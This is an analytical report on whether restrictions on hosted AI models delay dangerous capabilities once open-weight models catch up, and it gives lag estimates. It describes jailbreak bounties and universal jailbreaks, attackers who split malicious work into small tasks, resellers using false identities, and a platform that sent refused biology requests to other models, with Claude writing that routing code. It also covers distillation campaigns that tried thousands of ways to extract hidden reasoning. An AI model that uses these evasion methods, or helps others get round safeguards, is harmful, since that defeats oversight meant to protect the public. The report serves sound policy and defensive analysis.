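# Can restrictions on hosted AI models contain dangerous knowledge when open-weight models follow?

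## The question and the terms it turns on

Companies that build large AI models offer them to the public in two main ways. Some keep the model on their own servers or a partner's, and people use it through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. These are hosted models. Others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download. Either kind may help people with dangerous projects, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. A company that hosts its model can refuse to give that help, or withhold its strongest model from the public. But open-weight models follow some months behind, and their developers cannot control them after release. Some people conclude that restrictions on hosted models only delay the spread of dangerous capability. Whether they are right is a separate question from how much a delay is worth if they are.

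### What a developer controls before and after release

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that hold what it has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A *hosted model* has weights that stay private on its developer's or a partner's servers. An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper whose dealings with you some companies control, while others let you take it home and do whatever you want with it.

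These downloadable models are usually not "open source", though people often call them that. Most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes access as a spectrum, from systems that a company uses only internally to releases of weights, data and code together. The step that matters for this report is the release of the weights.

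| Control | Hosted model | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests | The refusal training comes with the weights, and a user can undo it |
| Filter | A separate program reads each answer and blocks it if it looks dangerous | The developer can publish such a filter, but nobody has to run it |
| Monitor | The developer can look for patterns of abuse in the traffic | The developer sees nothing |
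| Ban | The developer closes the account | There is no account to close |
| Patch | A fix reaches every user at once | A fix reaches those who choose to install it |
| Withdraw | The developer switches the model off | The copies stay where they are |

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives much the same list for hosted models, adds limits on how many requests a user may send, and says that a developer loses all these controls over a copy once someone downloads it. Anthropic, which hosts the model Claude, used several of them in 2026. It found accounts using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and would probably never have known about them if they had been using a downloaded model. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards.

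A firm that serves an open-weight model from its own machines can still filter requests and ban customers, but it can't stop anyone from running a copy elsewhere without those controls. As Tse and colleagues point out, a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are out.

Open release can still be the right choice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sets out the benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Users can run the model without sending data to anyone, adapt it to their own work, and keep using the same version even if the provider changes its own. Some kinds of safety research also need the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that some models might enable acute misuse if open, while others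 might hinder science or concentrate power if closed.

### Three things called dangerous knowledge

"Dangerous knowledge" can mean facts that a person could look up, such as which germ causes which disease. It can also mean know-how, the skill of applying facts to plan a procedure, see why it failed and decide what to try next. Or it can mean work that the model does itself as an *agent*, a model connected to tools that takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one.

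Testers measure factual knowledge, practical know-how and agent work separately. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry. Holders of doctorates scored about 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set, and models had outscored the biology experts by early 2024. These questions cover experiment design as well as facts. To test know-how, AISI had people without a scientific background write laboratory plans for recovering a virus. Those with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with those who had only the internet. To test agent work, AISI has models attack simulated company networks. One of these networks takes 32 steps to take over, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

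The distinction matters because the word "contain" suggests keeping a secret, and only facts can be kept secret by limiting who hears them. Most of the facts in question are already in libraries, so a model that declines to recite them provides little protection. A model acquires know-how along with its general ability in biology or programming, rather than from any single sentence, and the skill used to fix a failed vaccine experiment also helps fix other experiments. A second developer can therefore produce the same know-how by training its own model well, without stealing anything or seeing the first developer's work. Agent work is even less like a secret and more like a supply of labour. The host decides who may use its agents, but that decision stops mattering to an attacker once somebody else offers equally good agents to everyone.

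AI is usually compared to nuclear weapons, but it seems to lack a physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute says that nuclear nonproliferation is at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on that bottleneck. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner asks what would have happened if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept shrinking. Inspectors could have watched the big enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner thinks AI is similar. The cost of training the best model of the day keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls fast. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only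 a couple of years later.

### Lag, capability gap, uplift and preparation window

Four terms do most of the work in what follows, and people mix them up constantly. The numbers in these examples are invented.

The *lag* is the time between a hosted model reaching some level and the first open-weight model reaching it. If a hosted model scores 60 on a test of finding software flaws on 1 March, and the first open-weight model to score 60 appears on 1 September, the lag at that level is six months. Until the open-weight model appears, we know only that the lag is at least as long as the time that has already passed.

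The *capability gap* is the difference in score on the same day. If the best hosted model has reached 78 by 1 September, the gap is 18 points. With steady progress the two are linked:

gap = lag × speed of the frontier

where the *frontier* is the highest level that any released model has shown. Here that is six months times three points a month. If the frontier speeds up to six points a month and the lag stays put, the gap doubles to 36 points. So "open models are falling further behind" and "open models are as close as ever" can both be true at once, one in points and the other in months.

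*Uplift* is how much more likely, faster or cheaper a harmful project becomes with the model than with the best alternative available without it. Suppose 2 in 100 novices would succeed at some task with books and a search engine, and 6 in 100 with a new open-weight model. The new model triples their chances compared with books and search. But if 5 in 100 would already succeed with last year's open-weight model, the new one adds only one success in 100. AISI's figure of 4.7 is easy to misread because it is a ratio of odds, not of chances. If 10 in 100 people could write a feasible plan using the internet alone, multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise that to about 34 in 100. If 50 in 100 could, it would rise to about 82.

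The *preparation window* is the period in which defenders can act on a capability before it is available without safeguards. AISI calls this "preparation time" and Toner calls it an "adaptation buffer". It can differ from the lag. Suppose the company with the hosted model lets software makers use it from 1 April, a month after the model reached 60. They then have five months before the capability is available without safeguards on 1 September. If they need four months to fix the flaws the model finds, and hospitals need another two to install the fixes, the hospitals finish on 1 October, having been exposed for a month. The window can also open before any model has the capability, because, as Toner points out, a good forecast lets defenders start early.

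### The argument

With the terms in place, the case that restrictions only delay goes like this.

1. While only hosted models have a dangerous capability, their safeguards hold it back from people who would misuse it.
2. After a lag, an open-weight model reaches the same level.
3. People who download that model can remove its safeguards.
4. A model at that level gives serious uplift to people who can obtain and run it.

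Therefore restrictions on hosted models delay dangerous access by at most the lag.

The words "at most" are there because premise 1 may overstate the delay. Someone who gets around a hosted model's safeguards on the first day is not delayed at all. Weights can also leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

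Premise 2 is a forecast about what companies will do. It holds only as long as somebody can build a model near the frontier and is willing to release its weights. It is also linked to premise 1, because one way to catch up is *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company that restricts access to its best model may slow competitors trying to imitate it as well as people trying to misuse it, and the restriction would then cause part of the lag.

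Premises 1 to 3 are enough to show that restriction creates a delay of some length. Premise 4 is meant to show that the end of that delay matters, and its last few words are important. The largest open-weight models need a good deal of computing power and expertise to run and adapt, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk from them to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. This is somewhat reassuring about lone amateurs, but less so about criminal organisations.

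The conclusion also concerns a fixed level of capability, while hosted models keep improving. In the invented example, an attacker in September gets what the frontier could do in March, while defenders may have the September frontier. Some people conclude from this that defenders always stay ahead. Toner grants that this can work to some extent in some cases, but would not base a whole strategy on it.

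Even if the argument is sound, restrictions that only delay access can still be useful, though people on both sides of the debate often assume otherwise. Toner accepts similar premises and rejects an indefinite ban on access as ineffective and harmful to freedom, but still values the current practice of releasing open equivalents late, because of what defenders can do in the meantime. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, likewise want societies to put more effort into reducing the harm from capabilities that do spread. The value of a delay therefore depends on how long the defences take. AISI's latest estimate of the lag in cyber security is four to seven months, which may be plenty for patching a program but is not enough to develop a universal flu vaccine, one of the biological defences Toner lists. The matter became more urgent in April 2026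 with Anthropic's hosted model Mythos Preview, one of two models behind some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen.

### An early case: GPT-2

A smaller version of this dispute took place in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would withhold the full model, training data and code for fear of fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI published a much smaller version instead. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the results, but said its strategy would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications.

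The company then adopted what it called staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account, reports that the company released the 124-million-parameter version in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. Selected research partners got the larger versions earlier.

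Other groups replicated GPT-2 in less than nine months. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them, none of which had published a full-size copy. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his but changed his mind after talking to researchers. He later wrote in an *Addendum* that his copy performed significantly worse than the original. Two days after OpenAI's August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent master's graduates of Brown University, put their version online for anyone to download. They and their colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that they had no prior experience in language modelling. They adapted the published code of a similar model and rebuilt the training data from web links shared on Reddit. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied free.

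That makes a lag of roughly six months, though the copy may not have fully matched the original. Miles Brundage of OpenAI told WIRED that nobody had had time to test it properly, and that the pair's own figures suggested it was slightly weaker than the full GPT-2. More importantly, the delay ended because a single team chose to release its model, while several groups that already had the capability were holding back.

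The pair thought the software posed little risk, and OpenAI's own report had found the 774-million-parameter version, by then public, roughly as good as the full model at producing fake news. Their copy therefore provided little uplift over the best alternative. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far and acknowledged that motivated actors could replicate such models anyway. GPT-2 is therefore decent evidence for premise 2 but almost none for premise 4.

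OpenAI used the time for research. Its partners at Cornell University found that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next-largest model. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Its own researchers built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but they judged that rate too low to rely on the detector alone.

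Opinions on the staged release of GPT-2 were divided at the time. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said staged release had not been particularly useful for something so easy to replicate, but might set a precedent. Cohen was more critical. He argued that language models were themselves the best tools for spotting machine-written text, so withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

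## How well restrictions on a hosted model hold

Premise 1 is that safeguards on a hosted model keep its dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them. Companies and outside testers have measured this fairly well for biological and chemical weapons, but much less well for everything else. A competitor can also copy a capability by training its own model on the hosted model's harmless answers. The most detailed figures on this copying come from Anthropic, which competes with the firms it accuses.

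### What happens to a request

When someone asks a hosted model to help plan a dangerous experiment, the company can start by checking the account. It may know the user's country and payment card, and it may run a trusted access scheme, which gives vetted users a more capable or less restricted model than the public. Anthropic does not serve customers in China, Russia or Iran, keeps its Mythos models from the general public, and can demand proof of identity from an account that looks suspicious. People often evade these checks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's account of abuse it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes resellers who open thousands of accounts under false identities and sell access to them. In another case, criminals used a victim's API key, in effect a password for software, for about three weeks.

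The request then reaches the model, which has been trained to refuse some things. This is weak protection against a determined user. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked only 14% of them on its own. Newer models can also fail to refuse, especially when they work as agents. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 more vulnerable to misuse in some tests where they operated a computer. In some of these tests, the models knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons.

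Companies therefore add filters. An input filter reads the request, and an output filter reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. The filters are separate from the model, so a user who has persuaded the model to help still has to get the answer past them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Anthropic's post, compares this arrangement to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a request gets through only where the holes line up.

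Filters judge one conversation at a time, so a company also has to look for patterns across conversations and accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian hacker, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the hacker broke the work into smaller tasks. Someone who reviews the whole account can see how those tasks fit together. That review requires records, but some services run under agreements that nobody will keep the content of conversations. At least one reseller used such a service to hide what its customers were asking.

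A company that hosts a model can close accounts it judges dangerous. Anthropic has published an analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. A ban prevents further help, but users keep what they have already built. Weapon makers in Yemen who used Claude to write guidance software had already built an offline simulation toolkit when Anthropic banned them. A consultant in Mali lost his account after building a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service, but the system runs on a local model and no longer needed Claude.

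### What filters stop

One leaked answer is not enough to make a weapon. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice needs specific, detailed help with nearly every step, and that this help must be reliable because a novice can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. They therefore worry most about the *universal jailbreak*, a single approach that works on nearly every dangerous question in a subject and effectively gives its user a model without safeguards.

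Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many questions, for a prototype of its filters. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,200 to 7,400 hours in total trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some extracted harmful information, but nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. But the prototype was not practical to deploy because it refused too many harmless requests and cost a lot to run.

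Anthropic then built a more usable version and tested it against the 10,000 generated jailbreaks. The share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and invited the public to attack it. In total, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. The safeguards held for five days, and then four people got detailed answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that it made the task easier by fixing none of the flaws during the week and by letting participants learn at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, which a real weapon maker would have to find out in the laboratory.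 These are fair points, although a government weapons programme would also have more than a week.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents the successor to the 2025 filters, which read the request and the answer separately and so could miss an answer that looked harmless on its own. The new system reads them together. A first check, which uses the model's own internal activity and takes very little compute, covers all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a filter that takes more. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours and found one serious flaw, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. No tester got detailed answers to all eight.

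The new system also needs only 3.5% of the computing power that the previous filters needed. If those filters added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as in the 2025 test, the new ones add less than 1%, which removes one of the main excuses for not having a filter. When Anthropic ran the new system silently on a month of real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests.

It is less certain that the new filter is stronger than the previous generation. In a comparable test of that generation, testers found 13 serious flaws in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would have found three or four in their 198,000 attempts on the new filter, but they found one. A filter no better than the old one would do at least that well about 12% of the time by chance. Skilled attackers still sometimes defeat filters like these, and experts working outside the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak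 for an earlier version of the new design.

Getting past a filter may also reduce the model's ability. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% and 32.3% under two kinds of attack. An attacker who gets past a strong model's safeguards might therefore get the help of a much weaker one. Relying on this would be unwise, because the two results differed so much and the researchers expect that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's ability less.

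Anthropic ran these tests on its own filters. The best independent evidence comes from AISI, which had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by late 2025. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. But jailbreaking had become harder. AISI describes two leading models, released six months apart, that were both tested on biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known flaw, while the second took more than seven hours and a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

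Seven hours is a serious obstacle for an amateur but a modest one for a professional team. It is also close to the best case for defenders, because biology is one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI found it much easier to get models to help with other kinds of misuse, and models sometimes answered forbidden requests without a jailbreak. Basic, publicly available attacks worked on some recent models. More capable models were not noticeably better defended, and differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI thinks resistance depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its safeguards.

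Premise 1 is therefore true of some companies and subjects, and barely true of others. An attacker can choose between companies, so the public's protection depends on the least defended model that has the dangerous capability. AISI's published figures cover models up to October 2025, so they predate Anthropic's newer filter.

### Small error rates and large numbers

A filter that misses 0.5% of dangerous attempts sounds very good, but whether it is depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

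1 − 0.995ⁿ

where n is the number of attempts. After 10 attempts the chance is about 5%. After 200 it is about 63%. A company that closes an account after 10 blocked requests therefore gets much more protection out of the same filter than one that lets the user keep trying.

But that only works if new accounts are hard to get. Someone with 20 accounts can make 10 attempts on each, which brings the chance back to 63%. The true figure could easily be higher, because attempts are not independent and attackers learn from the ones that fail.

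But one success does little for a novice who needs many answers. Getting eight answers past this filter would take 1,600 attempts on average, and a company that watches its traffic would have a good chance of noticing. A universal jailbreak removes that protection, because an attacker with one no longer needs luck for each answer.

Filters also raise false alarms. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags about 100 harmless ones and at most one dangerous one. Even at the 0.05% that Anthropic's newer system flagged in real traffic, there would be about 50 flags for each dangerous request. A company can block an answer because of a single flag, since a harmless user loses only that answer, but it shouldn't ban the user, because almost everyone it banned this way would be harmless.

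Repeated flags are only somewhat better evidence than a single flag, because some users set off far more false alarms than others. A vaccine researcher may set off a biology filter every day, while someone asking for recipes probably never will. Cybersecurity has the same problem. CBS News reports that safeguards on hosted models blocked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while it was investigating an attack on its own servers. To tell these users from attackers, a model provider needs to know who they are and what they are working on.

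### What Anthropic found on its own service

Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure about biological weapons covered five cases. The users were working scientists. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of them meant harm. The filters were built to stop novices, so scientists are a harder test.

The first case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to do gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus at a military research institute. Such research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Anthropic says its filter blocked every related exchange.

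Anthropic's investigators then traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries that Anthropic does not serve. Its developer had built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model whenever Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the other companies and the authorities, but the operator returned within days and changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developer presented the job as a way to reduce needless refusals. The virus research also continued, and Claude edited some of the written results.

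In this case the filter worked as intended, and monitoring uncovered a whole network from one blocked request. But the ban lasted only days, and the users switched to another company's model. The restrictions on the hosted model did not stop them from getting help, though the users may have had to settle for a worse model.

Filters reduced the help another researcher got from Anthropic's models but did not stop it. The researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this subject on its stronger models, so the researcher did all the work on two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The company is assessing harm done through its own product, but its judgment is plausible because neither model could do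 expert-level biology.

In a third case, the help came from a strong model, Claude Opus 5. A reseller's customer had it write, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The model supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. The filter let the work through because its stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge of how a virus evades the immune system would be equally useful to someone who wanted to strengthen one.

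The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims. One told Claude to keep the identity of the substances vague in progress reports. The filters hardly interfered. Anthropic says this was intentional, because it built them to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not to assess new compounds that could become either a painkiller or a poison.

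Anthropic caught all of these cases, so they cannot show how many it missed. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company does not take the cases as a sign that an attack with Claude's help is near.

Anthropic concludes that a filter cannot allow beneficial work while blocking harmful work that looks the same, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer help with advanced biology. This seems right, but trusted access depends on knowing who the user is, and these users reached Claude through resellers, false identities and borrowed addresses. Vetting a user's laboratory, and not just an email account, would be harder to evade, though it would also exclude many honest scientists whose institutions a company cannot check.

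### How ability leaves through permitted answers

Distillation can transfer abilities from a hosted model without the model ever giving a forbidden answer. A model trained on a stronger model's answers can learn how the stronger model works through a problem as well as the facts it mentions, so written-out reasoning is especially valuable. Developers often use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to competitors who do it covertly, on an industrial scale and through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also says that OpenAI has been raising the same problem since early 2025 and that Google published its own findings in 2026.

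Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below are the totals divided by the length of each period, so they are rough.

| Developer and its models | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
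| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals do not show how much ability the companies gained from Claude, because not every exchange became training material. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from their own models. Moonshot saved at least some of these answers for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

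Anthropic names Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 as models that Alibaba trained with Claude's help, but it does not name any particular Kimi model. Moonshot calls Kimi K3 its most powerful open-weight model. According to CBS News, Moonshot says K3 still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some leading hosted models in certain categories. Anthropic's figures do not establish how much of that performance K3 owes to Claude. The figures come from one side of a commercial dispute, without a reply from the companies accused, and outsiders cannot check how Anthropic traced the accounts to those companies.

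If the figures are even roughly right, bans did not stop the copying. At its peak, Alibaba was sending nearly 3 million requests a day from about 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account. That is one request per account every 100 seconds, day and night, which should be much easier to spot than a scientist writing a grant application. Anthropic spotted the traffic and banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, but Alibaba moved to a second pool.

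Filters for dangerous content do little to stop distillation, because most of the requests are about programming and reasoning. Anthropic has built separate filters that look for signs of distillation, and Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. One developer responded by testing more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the full reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the developer then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

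### Does distillation carry dangerous abilities?

According to a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can look comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quotes this passage and replies that it is no longer consistently true. He tested whether models could find and exploit, unaided, ten security flaws that he and his colleagues had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. Zhipu's GLM 5.1, allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6.

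The flaws were not public, so the models could not have memorised them. But the test was small, with only ten private tasks, and Lebovic grants that newer American models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, beat GLM 5.1. The result is good evidence that a model accused of distillation can be at least as capable as its supposed source in a dangerous subject, but poor evidence that distillation was the reason. A model that outperforms its source must have gained some of its capability elsewhere, most likely from its developer's own training, which may also account for much of its remaining capability.

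Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) helped a model gain dangerous abilities, including biological and cyber ones, even when the answers contained little about those subjects. This fits the idea that know-how comes with general ability, but Anthropic published no figures showing the size of the effect. To measure it, someone would have to train one copy of a model on a stronger model's harmless answers, give another copy an equal amount of ordinary training, and compare the two on biology and hacking. A company can answer millions of programming questions without adding much to another model's biology skills if the effect is small, but if it is large, the hosted model's harmless answers help shorten the lag before open-weight models catch up, however good its filters are.

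Zhipu provides the clearest case of a developer directly pursuing a dangerous ability. Before it released GLM-5.3, its researchers built hacking exercises from public lists of software flaws and tried to collect solutions from Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Fable has stricter cyber safeguards than earlier models, and Anthropic says these disrupted the attempt until Zhipu gave up. Zhipu's staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public cannot use.

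This is some evidence that restrictions cause part of the lag, but how much is unknown. Zhipu got around the restrictions by taking solutions from a competitor with weaker safeguards, which also shows the limit of what one company can do alone.

A third way around a hosted model's restrictions is to steal its weights. The thief would have the complete model and could run it without the filters, which are separate programs on the company's servers. The company could not revoke the thief's access, as it can with a stolen API key. The effect on everyone else would depend on the thief. A spy agency would have good reason to keep the model to itself, while someone who posted it online would end the delay for everyone that day.

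## How far open models trail, and whether the distance is stable

Premise 2 is that an open-weight model reaches the level of the best hosted models after a lag. This has happened repeatedly since 2024, and nearly every estimate of the lag falls between two and ten months. That range is wide for planning, and much of it comes from differences in measurement. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released on 16 June 2026, was between 3.4 and nearly 7 months behind, depending on who tested it and which tests they used.

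### How to compute a lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on this index. Google's hosted Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5. So K2.6 was about five months behind when it was released.

The capability gap compares hosted and open models' scores on the same day. On 20 April the best hosted model in Epoch's table was GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7, so the gap was about 6 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4, and the gap rose to nearly 8 points, although the lag had grown by only three days.

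The lag also grows while nobody releases a better open model. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, tracks lags on a fixed version of an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, so that old and new scores stay comparable. *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news report from HeadTopics, gives his latest figures. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in late 2026, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, a hosted model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December neither model had changed, but the lag had grown to 93 days because K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model.

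The gap is shortest on the days open models are released, so an average over every day is longer than an average over release days. Epoch's 2026 figure covers every day from 1 January to 28 May, while Raschka's headline figures describe release days.

### The estimates

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and an average capability gap of 7 points. For the first five months of 2026, Epoch found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points. The four-month lag is well within the earlier confidence interval, and Epoch computed the two averages differently, so they are poor evidence that the lag is growing. The lag has also varied widely around these averages. In mid-2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best hosted model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until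 OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

A comparison of 17 benchmarks measured the lag on each one separately. For most of them, the authors set a threshold at every 5% of the score and recorded how long the first open-weight model took to pass it after the first hosted model did. By this measure, the lag in 2026 was four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't look up. The lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, made most of the judgments about which threshold crossings to count, though the authors overruled some.

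The two government institutes that test models both tested GLM-5.2. On AISI's 70 short cyber security tasks, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. In the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. In AISI's unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

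The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff used a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks. Because the formula accounts for difficulty, a model is not rated lower just for taking harder tests. CAISI reports ability on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. If one model solves half the tasks of some difficulty, a model 400 points better solves about 10 in 11.

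By this method, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. In cyber security, it was about as capable as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. GLM-5.2 also performed similarly to Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, which is reassuring because the two institutes used different tests.

Two more estimates use time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. A 2026 study by Lyptus Research put open models 5.7 months behind on hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, found a lag of 4.4 months using general time horizons published by the research organisation METR, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months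 behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy, but its figure is close to the other estimates.

Epoch has a separate index for cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Zhipu's newer model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the hosted frontier.

| Source | Period or date | What it measures | Lag in months |
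|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General index, near-ties count as catching up | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Same index, averaged over every day | 4, or 6 if near-ties do not count |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Score thresholds on separate tests | 4 to 6 on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| AISI | Open models of January to September 2025 | Cyber security | 6 to 10 |
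| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber security, short tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, by item response theory | 6 overall, 4 in cyber security |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | 2026 | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of general tasks | 4.4 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber security index | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | May 2024 to December 2026 | General index, on release days | Mostly 2 to 6 |

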